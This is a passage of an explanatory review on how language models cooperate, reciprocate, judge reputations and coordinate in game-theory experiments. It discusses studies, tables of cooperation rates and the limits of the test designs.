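The partner can be a fixed strategy, a copy of the same model or a different model. With a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, every model faces the same rule, and researchers can work out the best reply to it. In self-play, a model plays a copy of itself, as would happen if two customers used the same agent. But if both copies always cooperate, neither ever has to answer a defection. Games between different models are closer to what agents will meet in practice, but a low cooperation rate may then be partly due to the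 partner.

Affonso used all three kinds of partner. The study recorded 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper versions, played each other, themselves and the fixed strategies, with five repetitions of each pairing. The other nine, all leading models, played only the fixed strategies, once in each game, so their results are less precise.

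### How often models cooperate

The models performed similarly in games that reward skill. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, they scored between 0.62 and 0.85 out of 1. In games of strategic depth, where players must work out what others will do, they scored between 0.54 and 0.90. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was only 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth.

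Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites an average of about 37 per cent for people who play the prisoner's dilemma once. The comparison is rough because the models played repeated games and their rates combine ten different ones, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games about paying into a common pool and one about splitting a restaurant bill. The human figure also averages over people who differ greatly from one another, so a model with an unusual rate may still behave like some individuals.

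Successive versions of a model can behave very differently. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, cooperation fell eightfold, from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as 33-fold, but that figure is based on a comparison of GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

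Neither company's trend continued. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent, while the rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to how developers train their models, although comparing finished models cannot establish the cause.

### The reciprocity index

A cooperation rate does not show whether a model responds to its partner. Affonso therefore calculated how often each model cooperated immediately after its partner cooperated, P(C|C), and how often it did so immediately after its partner defected, P(C|D). The reciprocity index is the difference:

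reciprocity index = P(C|C) − P(C|D).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this is 92.8 − 4.5 = 88.3 percentage points. For GPT-4o Mini, it is 67.2 − 18.3 = 48.9. The table adds other models and two imaginary players.

| | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Reciprocity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 |
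| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always defects | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The imaginary players both score zero, although most people would rather deal with the one who always cooperates. The index measures only how much a player's conduct depends on the partner's last move, so researchers need to report both rates used to calculate it. Llama 3.3 70B has a negative index because it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, which would reward a partner for defecting.

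A higher index is not always better. GPT-4o Mini returned cooperation slightly more often than GPT-5.4 but scored lower only because it also forgave more defections. Some forgiveness is useful because it can end the alternating punishment that one mistake sets off between tit-for-tat players.

The index also helps to explain the large differences in cooperation rates. In the rounds behind these figures, Opus 4.6's partners had just cooperated 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano's only 31 per cent. If Opus 4.6 had kept the same two response rates but met partners who cooperated 31 per cent of the time, its own rate would have been

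0.31 × 92.8 + 0.69 × 4.5 ≈ 32 per cent.

GPT-5 Nano's own defection caused some of this, because partners such as tit-for-tat punish defection. The two models also played against different sets of partners, which partly explains the gap between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent. But GPT-5 Nano would have cooperated very little with any partner.

A high index can also arise without any reciprocity. Suppose two players each cooperate in the first five rounds of a ten-round game and defect in the last five, whatever the other does. Each cooperates in four of the five rounds that follow a partner's cooperation and in none of the four that follow a defection, so each scores 80. A partner who chooses at random prevents this, because its moves follow no trend that a player could happen to match. Affonso included such a partner but pooled its games with those of the other partners.

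### Telling tit-for-tat from a lasting grudge

A tit-for-tat player forgives a partner who cooperates again, while a player with a lasting grudge never forgives. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes each strategy by its replies to the four possible results of the previous round, which shows exactly where the two differ.

| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Lasting grudge |
|---|---|---|
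| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Player cooperated, partner defected | Defect | Defect |
| Player defected, partner cooperated | Cooperate | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect |

Tit-for-tat and the grudge give different replies only when the partner cooperates after the player has defected, so whether the index can distinguish them depends on how often this happens. If a partner cooperates in the first four rounds of a ten-round game and defects from then on, both strategies make the same moves and score 100.

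If the partner defects only in round four, tit-for-tat still scores 100, but the grudge-holder scores 37.5 because it cooperates in only three of the eight rounds that follow the partner's cooperation. This score does not prove that a player holds grudges, because a player that returned cooperation at random 37.5 per cent of the time and always answered defection with defection would score the same.

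Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they cooperated in fewer than 3 per cent of rounds after a defection. That evidence does not support the label, because a perfect tit-for-tat player never cooperates immediately after a defection either. GPT-4.1 also meets Affonso's stated criteria for a grudge-holder, with rates of 72.2 and 1.5 per cent, but Affonso classifies it as a strict reciprocator in the results. To tell whether these models hold grudges, researchers would have to look at what they did once a partner had returned to cooperation.

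Akata and colleagues found clearer evidence of unforgiving play in GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, which defected for the rest of the game after a partner had defected once. It also had trouble in a game where two players prefer different meeting places but would both rather meet than miss each other. The obvious solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 did not adapt to a partner who alternated. More generally, according to the summary of the study in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), models did well when self-interest was rewarded and worse when they had to coordinate.

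Partners can also change strategy permanently. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) switched the partner's strategy mid-game. The models changed their play but adapted less well than people did. A model may therefore reciprocate reliably with a consistent partner but be slow to detect when a partner has become more or less cooperative.

### When a partner shows regret

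In everyday life, people usually want to know why a partner let them down, but most game tests record a defection as a single letter, with no explanation or apology. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed the model a picture of its partner's face after each round, which is closer to an apology.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with instructions from an earlier experiment on people. The models chose between a green and a blue investment project for 20 rounds. Their partners followed scripts that were either generous or extortionate. Generous partners returned all cooperation and forgave some defections, while extortionate partners cooperated just enough to keep the other player interested. After taking advantage of the model, some partners looked regretful and others looked joyful.

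The partner's moves strongly affected the models, which cooperated on average 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. Facial expressions changed what the models expected their partners to do, but had no significant overall effect on what the models did. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a partner's regretful face as encouraging but still defected, explaining that the partner might otherwise expect to get away with it.

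A model that ignores a sad face may still understand it. A partner who keeps apologising while taking advantage deserves little trust, and facial expressions had only a small effect on people in the earlier experiment too. People also responded to their partner's moves much less consistently than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. After allowing for the other factors, the partner's strategy accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in people's cooperation, compared with 95 per cent for the model. This is partly because people differ from each other, whereas every run of a model uses the same weights.

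### The last round as a test of motive

A player may return cooperation because it benefits from keeping a partner happy or because returning it seems right. Both motives lead to the same moves for most of a game, but to different moves in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Affonso compared the models' last two rounds and cites studies in which people's cooperation settles at 10 to 20 per cent by the end.

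| | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change suggests that it had been cooperating only while doing so benefited it. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not apply end-of-game reasoning. A player who copied the partner's previous move and ignored the round number would produce the same flat line.

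The 57 per cent rate also combines results from very different partners. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round, while GPT-5.2 always defected against them. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and expression. All three generally defected against extortionate partners. Opus 4.6 may similarly have cooperated with nearly all its cooperative partners and almost none of the others, in which case the rate would reflect reciprocity through the last round rather than indecision.

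Last-round cooperation also varies among people. In the human data that de Melo and colleagues used for comparison, 171 of 329 people, or 52 per cent, cooperated with a generous partner in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were both more uniform than people, with one cooperating more often than people did and the other less often.

Defecting in the last round does not prove that a model is calculating its interests. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 per cent of last rounds. It seems to have reproduced a pattern from published experiments even though defecting earned it less.

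A partner who always cooperates provides a stronger test, because the player can defect in every round without being punished. A self-interested player would defect once it realised this, while a reciprocating player would keep cooperating. Affonso reports that the leading Claude models cooperated fully with such a partner in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

Das and Dube found the opposite in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after each sentence to measure its estimate of the partner's type and its likely move. In a round they examined closely, the model first became confident that the partner always cooperated, then switched to defection within about five sentences. Across 250 games, its estimate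 of the partner's type generally changed before its choice did.

The same model failed to reciprocate with tit-for-tat partners partly because it often misjudged them. As mutual defections filled its ten-round record, it increasingly mistook them for partners who always defect. It could have checked by cooperating once. With the payoffs used earlier, this would have meant giving up one point, but a tit-for-tat partner would have cooperated in the next round, making it possible to earn 3 points a round instead of 1.

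Together, these experiments show that models can reciprocate for different reasons, or at least behave as though they do. A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence because it may be a rationalisation. Das and Dube detected ideas such as fear of punishment in their model's internal activity even when they did not appear in its written reasoning.

### Changing partners

People cooperate less when they will not meet the same partner again, as direct reciprocity would predict. In an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), 92 people played 100 rounds with one partner and 96 played with partners who kept changing. Cooperation averaged 56.1 per cent with the same partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones.

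In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave five small open models a version of this game, and none reproduced the human pattern.

| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

Gemma's cooperation fell by 5 points when partners changed, the largest fall of any model, compared with almost 28 points for people. Phi and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed. Phi came close to the human average in some rounds of the changing-partner game, even though its cooperation had risen where people's had fallen. A model's average can therefore resemble the human one even when the model responds very differently to the situation.

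The set-up may have made the models look less responsive than they are. Gao and Raffo told the model that its partner would change, but paired it with an agent that had no memory rather than with a series of different partners. The instructions described the model as a human with a limited ability to work out the best strategy, and allowed it to answer only with a single letter. Qwen and its partners cooperated in every round, so Qwen's perfect score does not show how it would have responded to a defection.

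Larger models that reason before answering might notice that a partner they will not meet again cannot repay them. Affonso and de Melo and colleagues kept the same partner throughout each game, so their results do not show whether the models would cooperate less with strangers.

### How game tests can mislead

Neutral labels hide the name of the prisoner's dilemma, but a model may still recognise its payoffs. To check whether models were responding to the game they were given, de Melo and colleagues also had them play the harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were trying to match a partner's defection. The three newer models cooperated every time. They evidently distinguished the two games, which makes it less likely that they were repeating a textbook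 strategy in the prisoner's dilemma.

Asking a model whether it recognises a game is less useful, because in Bin Tareaf's experiments the answers did not predict how models played. None of the 12 open models in that study had an average cooperation rate within the 20 to 50 per cent range reported for people, whether they recognised the game or not.

Small changes in how a prompt is presented can affect a model's cooperation more than its partner does. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoffs. When they put this description in a bullet list instead of a paragraph, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell by 76 percentage points. The gap between the two formats was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about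 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed the history usually made a difference of less than 10 points.

Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms made GPT-5.2 more cooperative, and Leibo and colleagues would expect this, because people also ask what kind of situation they are in before they act. But a norm-follower should behave the same whether a situation is described in a bullet list or a paragraph. Affonso gave the models no character description and did not test alternative cover stories at scale. The reported rates therefore describe how each model behaves under one bare set of instructions, and a company that gives its agent a role and a goal could see quite different rates.

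The models also had nothing to gain or lose. In the experiment that supplied de Melo and colleagues' instructions, people earned $2.50 and tickets for a $30 lottery, while the models only read about the lottery. Offering models more points does not give them a real stake, though it can reveal misunderstandings. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Mistral Large became more likely to defect as the payoffs grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese for very small amounts, appeared to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them.

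When an agent buys or negotiates for a user, the real money at stake belongs to that user. A more realistic test would give the agent a user's budget and instructions and measure whether it still returned a favour when doing so reduced what the user received.

Developers have already replaced the leading models in all these studies with stronger ones, and the findings on cooperation may not hold for the new models. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini returned a partner's cooperation 67.2 per cent of the time, but the more capable GPT-5 Mini did so 10.5 per cent of the time. Old results are more informative for many other abilities, because a new model can usually do at least what its predecessor could.

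## Testing how a model judges those who help or refuse

Indirect reciprocity, in which people treat others according to their reputations, works only if those who see someone help or refuse judge that person sensibly. Almost all the language models tested so far approve of helping someone with a good reputation and disapprove of refusing to. They differ on how to judge refusing to help someone with a bad reputation, as do people and theorists. In simulated societies, models have sustained cooperation through reputation, but results vary between models and often between runs.

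### Four cases and sixteen rules

In a scenario from *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Alice and Bob work in a restaurant. Alice always agrees to cover other people's night shifts, while Bob rarely does, even when he has time. Bob asks Alice to take his shift so that he can go to a concert, and she refuses. Their colleagues must decide whether to think less of her.

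Theorists simplify the problem by giving everyone either a good or a bad reputation. An observer sees whether a donor helps or refuses a recipient, and knows the recipient's reputation. That makes four cases. A rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation in each case, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Researchers have studied four of these rules the most.

| | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
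|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, Alice loses her good reputation, even though she refused Bob only because of his record. Colleagues who help only people with good reputations will then refuse her and lose their own. Under simple standing and stern judging, Alice keeps her good reputation. These two rules differ on Carol, who agrees to take Bob's shift. She keeps her good reputation under simple standing but loses it under stern judging, because she helped someone who never helps others. Under shunning, Alice and Carol both get bad reputations, so colleagues risk theirs whether they help Bob or refuse him.

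Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, note that theorists disagree on how to judge people like Alice. They propose leaving a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient has a bad one. Ordinary people seem undecided too, judging by the title of an experimental study, *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*.

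### How well reputations must be known

Suppose that each person is a donor once and a recipient once. Helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b. Everyone else helps unless they know that the recipient has a bad name, and q is the probability that they know. Someone who helps ends up with b − c. Someone who refuses pays nothing, but receives help only from a donor who has not heard about it, and so can expect (1 − q)b. Helping pays better when

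b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a Swiss experiment in which students could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. The threshold above which helping earns more than refusing is therefore 2/4, so donors must know a recipient's reputation more than half the time. If they know it 70 per cent of the time, a helper gains 2 francs and a refuser 1.20. At 40 per cent, the helper still gains 2 francs, but the refuser gains 2.40.

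This condition makes refusing to help disadvantageous, but cooperation can still break down. Under image scoring, people who help everyone, including those who never help, do as well as people who help selectively. If these unconditional helpers become common, refusing becomes advantageous again. Cooperation therefore also depends on whether observers approve of people who withhold help from those who do not deserve it.

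### Twenty-one models as judges

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on the four cases. Each prompt named a donor and a recipient, and stated whether the model had previously thought the recipient good or bad and whether the donor had chosen to help. The model then had to call the donor "good" or "bad". The combinations of five wordings, 240 pairs of names and nine contexts, such as a request for money, gave 10,800 prompts for each case and 43,200 in all.

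They counted each "good" as 1 and each "bad" as 0, then averaged the answers for each case. The four averages describe a model's rule, which can fall between the textbook rules. The table shows how often six of the models approved of the donor.

| | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0.4% | 95.6% | 13.5% | Image scoring |
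| GPT-4o | 100% | 19.7% | 99.7% | 68.5% | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 82.6% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1% | 0% | 46.1% | 0.7% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72.3% | 50.6% | None |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 83.5% | None (approves of nearly everyone) |

Fifteen of the 21 models approved of helping a bad recipient at least 95 per cent of the time. Approval of refusing to help one ranged from 0.7 to 83.5 per cent and averaged 42 per cent. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing, taking more account of who the donor had refused.

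Models were almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the request was specific and the prompt spelled out the cost and benefit of helping than when the request was vague. People might well make the same distinction, since some of the specific requests came from someone who needed money to eat. The effect of names is harder to defend. On average, models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman.

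Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to answer, especially when the donor had refused and the prompt did not mention costs. Pires and colleagues left these replies out, so the averages for these two models cover only the cases in which they gave a judgement. But withholding judgement may be the most sensible response to a story of a few lines, and it resembles what Sasaki and colleagues recommend for bad recipients.

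### How much cooperation the models' rules would support

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who all adopt one model's verdicts. Each person always helps, never helps or helps only those with a good name, and people tend to copy whoever is doing better. Help is worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gives up, and people occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, people helped in about 96 per cent of encounters under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. Most of the models' rules fell between image scoring and simple standing. GPT-4o's rule led to less cooperation than its similarity to simple standing would suggest, because it sometimes approved of refusing to help people with a good name.

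These figures assume that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. When observers formed their opinions privately, cooperation under Llama 3.3's rule fell almost to zero. If half the restaurant staff think well of Bob and half think badly of him, then under stern judging, Alice's refusal to help him gives her a bad name with the first group and a good name with the second. The staff then disagree about Alice as well, and will soon disagree about anyone who helps or refuses her. Image scoring prevents this because Bob's reputation does not affect Alice's. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule therefore supported moderate cooperation whether reputations were public or private.

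Four of the models also answered the questions after being told that the goal was to maximise cooperation, and all four moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping bad recipients rose from 62 to 87 per cent, and its approval of refusing them fell from 70 to 44 per cent. This would be a good change if reputations were private, but other rules would support more cooperation if they were public, and the instructions did not specify which. The models may have approved of cooperative acts without working out what their approval would encourage.

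Another instruction asked the models to consider what would happen if everyone judged as they did. Given this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B condemned almost everyone, and its approval of helping a good person fell from 85 to 2 per cent.

### A society of donors over ten generations

Pires and colleagues asked models to judge others but did not make them give anything up to help. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had models act on reputations. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds of a donor game. In each round, half the agents were donors who could give any share of their units to a recipient, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be. Each donor saw how much the recipient had last given, how much the agent who received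 that gift had given before that, and the same information for that agent's earlier partner.

Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before the game. The six that finished with the most units survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores. The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times with each model. If everyone had always given everything, the average holding would have grown from 10 units to 30,720.

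Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Developers have replaced these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

The differences between runs of the same model may be more lasting. Claude's agents built up cooperation in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need a minimum level of generosity for cooperation to start. But if the starting level made no difference, the two failed runs would still have had the two lowest levels by chance one time in ten.

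The option to pay to reduce a recipient's holdings helped Claude agents, which used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer.

Donors may also have needed to know more than the recipient's last action. When the researchers removed information about earlier steps, cooperation grew less with Claude and stopped growing with Gemini. The agents might have used that information to excuse justified refusals, as in simple standing, or just to estimate how generous the whole group was.

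One of Claude's tenth-generation strategies fits the second explanation better. In most cases, the donor gives 19 per cent plus a weighted average of three earlier donations: 76 per cent of the weight goes to the recipient's, 19 per cent to that of the recipient's last partner and 5 per cent to the one before. Suppose that the recipient last gave 30 per cent and the earliest donation was 50 per cent. Leaving out the strategy's small adjustments, the donor gives

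- 46 per cent if the recipient's last partner had given 10 per cent;
- 60 per cent if that partner had given 80 per cent.

Under simple standing, giving little to a mean partner is more excusable than giving little to a generous one. This strategy does the opposite, because it rewards the recipient for having met someone generous. It is only one example, but it shows that cooperation can grow without agents learning to excuse justified refusals.

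Cooperation may also have grown for reasons other than the survival of successful strategies. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less so. So the models may have shifted the strategies in a consistent direction each time they rewrote them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) checks for this bias by adding a comparison without selection, but it uses a market rather than a donor game.

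### Later experiments with reputation

Later studies with newer models have also changed the design. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used a different method of selection, and GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models tested. OpenAI's earlier model had been the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced the record of donations with gossip. After each encounter, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, and agents saw only their own encounters and these messages. The researchers told agents to pursue their own long-term interest. In games with no fixed end, the four models they class as reasoning models never helped without gossip, but helped between 69 and 100 per cent of the time with it. Results again varied between runs. For Qwen3-235B,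 which averaged 69 per cent, the standard error over five runs was 24 percentage points. When the agents knew the game would end after a set number of rounds, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip.

The agents also relied on the ordinary meaning of words. Cooperation dropped sharply when they could send only a 1 or a 0 and had not agreed which was favourable. They did not reliably create the shared signal of approval they needed, although other experiments test more directly whether groups of models can form conventions.

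*CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation sustained much less cooperation among models than repeated play with the same partner did. Cooperation fell slightly when models had more detailed information about a partner's past. Models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. A model can therefore fail to reward good conduct even when it has the information it needs to do so.

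### Judgement or recall

Image scoring and its rivals have been in the literature for decades, so a model could judge soundly by recalling the theory. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) raises a similar concern about games whose prompts state the payoffs, since models are likely to recognise them. It adds that in the donor game the researchers also supply the agents' goal. The results therefore show that models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but they don't show what models would treat as important without one.

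Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested models on a problem whose answer was not yet in the literature. Three players each decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows and is then shared equally. The researchers checked all 262,144 combinations of judging rule and strategy and found 128 that sustain cooperation especially well. All 128 involve approving of a player who pays in when both partners have good reputations, and of a player with a good reputation who holds back when exactly one partner has a bad one.

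The researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game. Given only the basic situation, both models mostly approved of paying in and disapproved of holding back, as in image scoring. When the prompt also summarised what successful two-player rules have in common, they became more willing to approve of holding back, especially when both partners had bad names. When only one partner had a bad name, they approved of holding back in a minority of cases. The models applied the known theory to the closest equivalent of a bad recipient, but did not work out the new rule.

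Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving. In NormReact, by contrast, models overestimated how harshly people would react, though predicting other people's sanctions is a different task from giving a verdict. The prompts' wording may have contributed to the leniency. The researchers called the actions X and Y to avoid loaded terms, but they described X as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden" for the group, which already sounds like praise. People might also reject the new rule for a good reason, since holding back hurts the innocent partner as well as the guilty one, but the researchers did not test people. Their experiment separates recalling a theory from extending it, but tacit knowledge means judging as a community does, and a community may never have worked out which rule is most stable.

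A better test would use an invented workplace whose members judge by one of the 16 rules, chosen at random. The model would read their conversations about who covered for whom, without anyone stating the rule, and then judge new cases. One clear verdict on each of the four cases is enough to identify the rule, and a model that guessed would get all four right only one time in 16. Researchers usually study only four of the 16 rules, so recalling the theory would help little.

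The conversations should also include distinctions that the four cases leave out. Alice might refuse Bob because she has already worked three nights in a row. Or she might cite his record as the reason when she has refused everyone that month. The theory does not distinguish between these refusals, but colleagues probably would, and a model that had learned their standards should predict how their judgments differ. People would need to judge the same conversations so that their answers could be compared with the model's. Finally, Alice should ask the model for a favour, to test whether its judgment of her affects how it responds.

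## Testing whether models coordinate silently and form norms in groups

Alice and Bob's colleagues need a shared rule for judging the two of them, and groups often form such rules without discussion. Language models agree with each other easily, partly because they are alike, but they are worse at predicting what people will find obvious. Groups of models also settle on shared conventions when researchers reward them for matching. It is much less clear which norms they would form if nobody gave them a goal.

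### Choosing alike without talking

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if they name the same one. If they chose at random, they would win one time in 100. The rules don't favor any number, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out and each player expects the other to notice them too. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. To find one, a player has to know what their partner will think obvious, which may depend on where the partner lives.

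In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, each with a short list of answers. One Nottingham list was Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players had to pick any answer, guess a partner's answer, or try to give the same answer as the partner.

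The researchers measured agreement by the chance that two players drawn at random gave the same answer. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, this chance is

Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Suppose that seven of ten people choose Saturday night, two choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. The chance that two people picked at random from the group chose the same option is (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or about 0.49. Multiplying this by five, the number of options, gives a score of 2.44. Random answers would score 1 on average, and complete agreement would score 5.

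The table shows the average scores for people and for two families of open models.

| | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people or better. But trying to match answers raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 in both cities for Qwen. Most of the models' agreement was already there when they had no reason to agree, because their similar weights and training led to similar answers. People, by contrast, changed their answers to suit a partner.

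Mixing model families removes some of this advantage. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, people coordinated clearly better than the models in Nottingham, but the models remained competitive in Amsterdam.

People who work with a model will care more about whether it matches people than whether it matches other models. To measure how well a model matches people, Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On the coordination questions, adding the model lowered the human score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. A group can therefore coordinate well internally and still coordinate poorly with another group.

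### What stands out to a model

People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list of times, while the models split between two answers. People chose money from a list of prizes that also included champagne, chocolate, a trophy and nothing, while models most often chose chocolate. Many models chose 1979 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime number, which is a sound reason but one that few people would think of.

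Some of these mistakes were easy to correct. When Aharon and colleagues told the models that they were from Nottingham, that their partner was a person from Nottingham, and that they should choose what both would like, the models chose Saturday night almost every time. They evidently had the relevant knowledge but had not used it, much as agents in NormAct often overlooked norms until the instructions mentioned them.

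The new instructions also changed the partner. In the original version, the researchers told each model that its partner was another language model, so it had a fair reason not to answer as a person from Nottingham would. Some of the apparent ignorance of human focal points may therefore be due to the original instructions. Even with the new instructions, adding GPT-oss-120B to the human group lowered the coordination score by 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

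The hint about culture did not help with a list of places: Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever place came first. When the researchers instead recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, models switched to Ontario, the only one in Canada. Their coordination score was then 2.86, almost equal to the human score of 2.88, but a model choosing Ontario would usually fail to match a person, since most people chose Florida.

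The researchers varied how much GPT-oss reasoned before answering and found that longer reasoning did not clearly improve coordination either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option, which doesn't help when each player sees the list in a different order. With the hint about Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because the local football club won the league that year, although most people chose 2000. With more reasoning, the model found more ways an option could be special, but it still didn't know which one its partner would use.

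Models did better when the layout of a game suggested the answer. In a bargaining game, two players each have a square on a board, and each silently assigns every disc to one of them. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. An obvious solution is to give each disc to the nearer player. GPT-oss-120B played much like someone following that rule. Two people together averaged 51.5 points across the games, while the model and the recorded human moves it was matched with together scored about 61. Two players who claimed every disc for themselves would together have lost 41.6 points.

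Most of the evidence comes from open models that were already behind the leading ones, and the human answers date from 2010 or earlier. Newer models may have learned more about Nottingham, but they would still need to identify whether their partner is a person, a copy of themselves or a different model, because each calls for a different answer.

### How a convention forms

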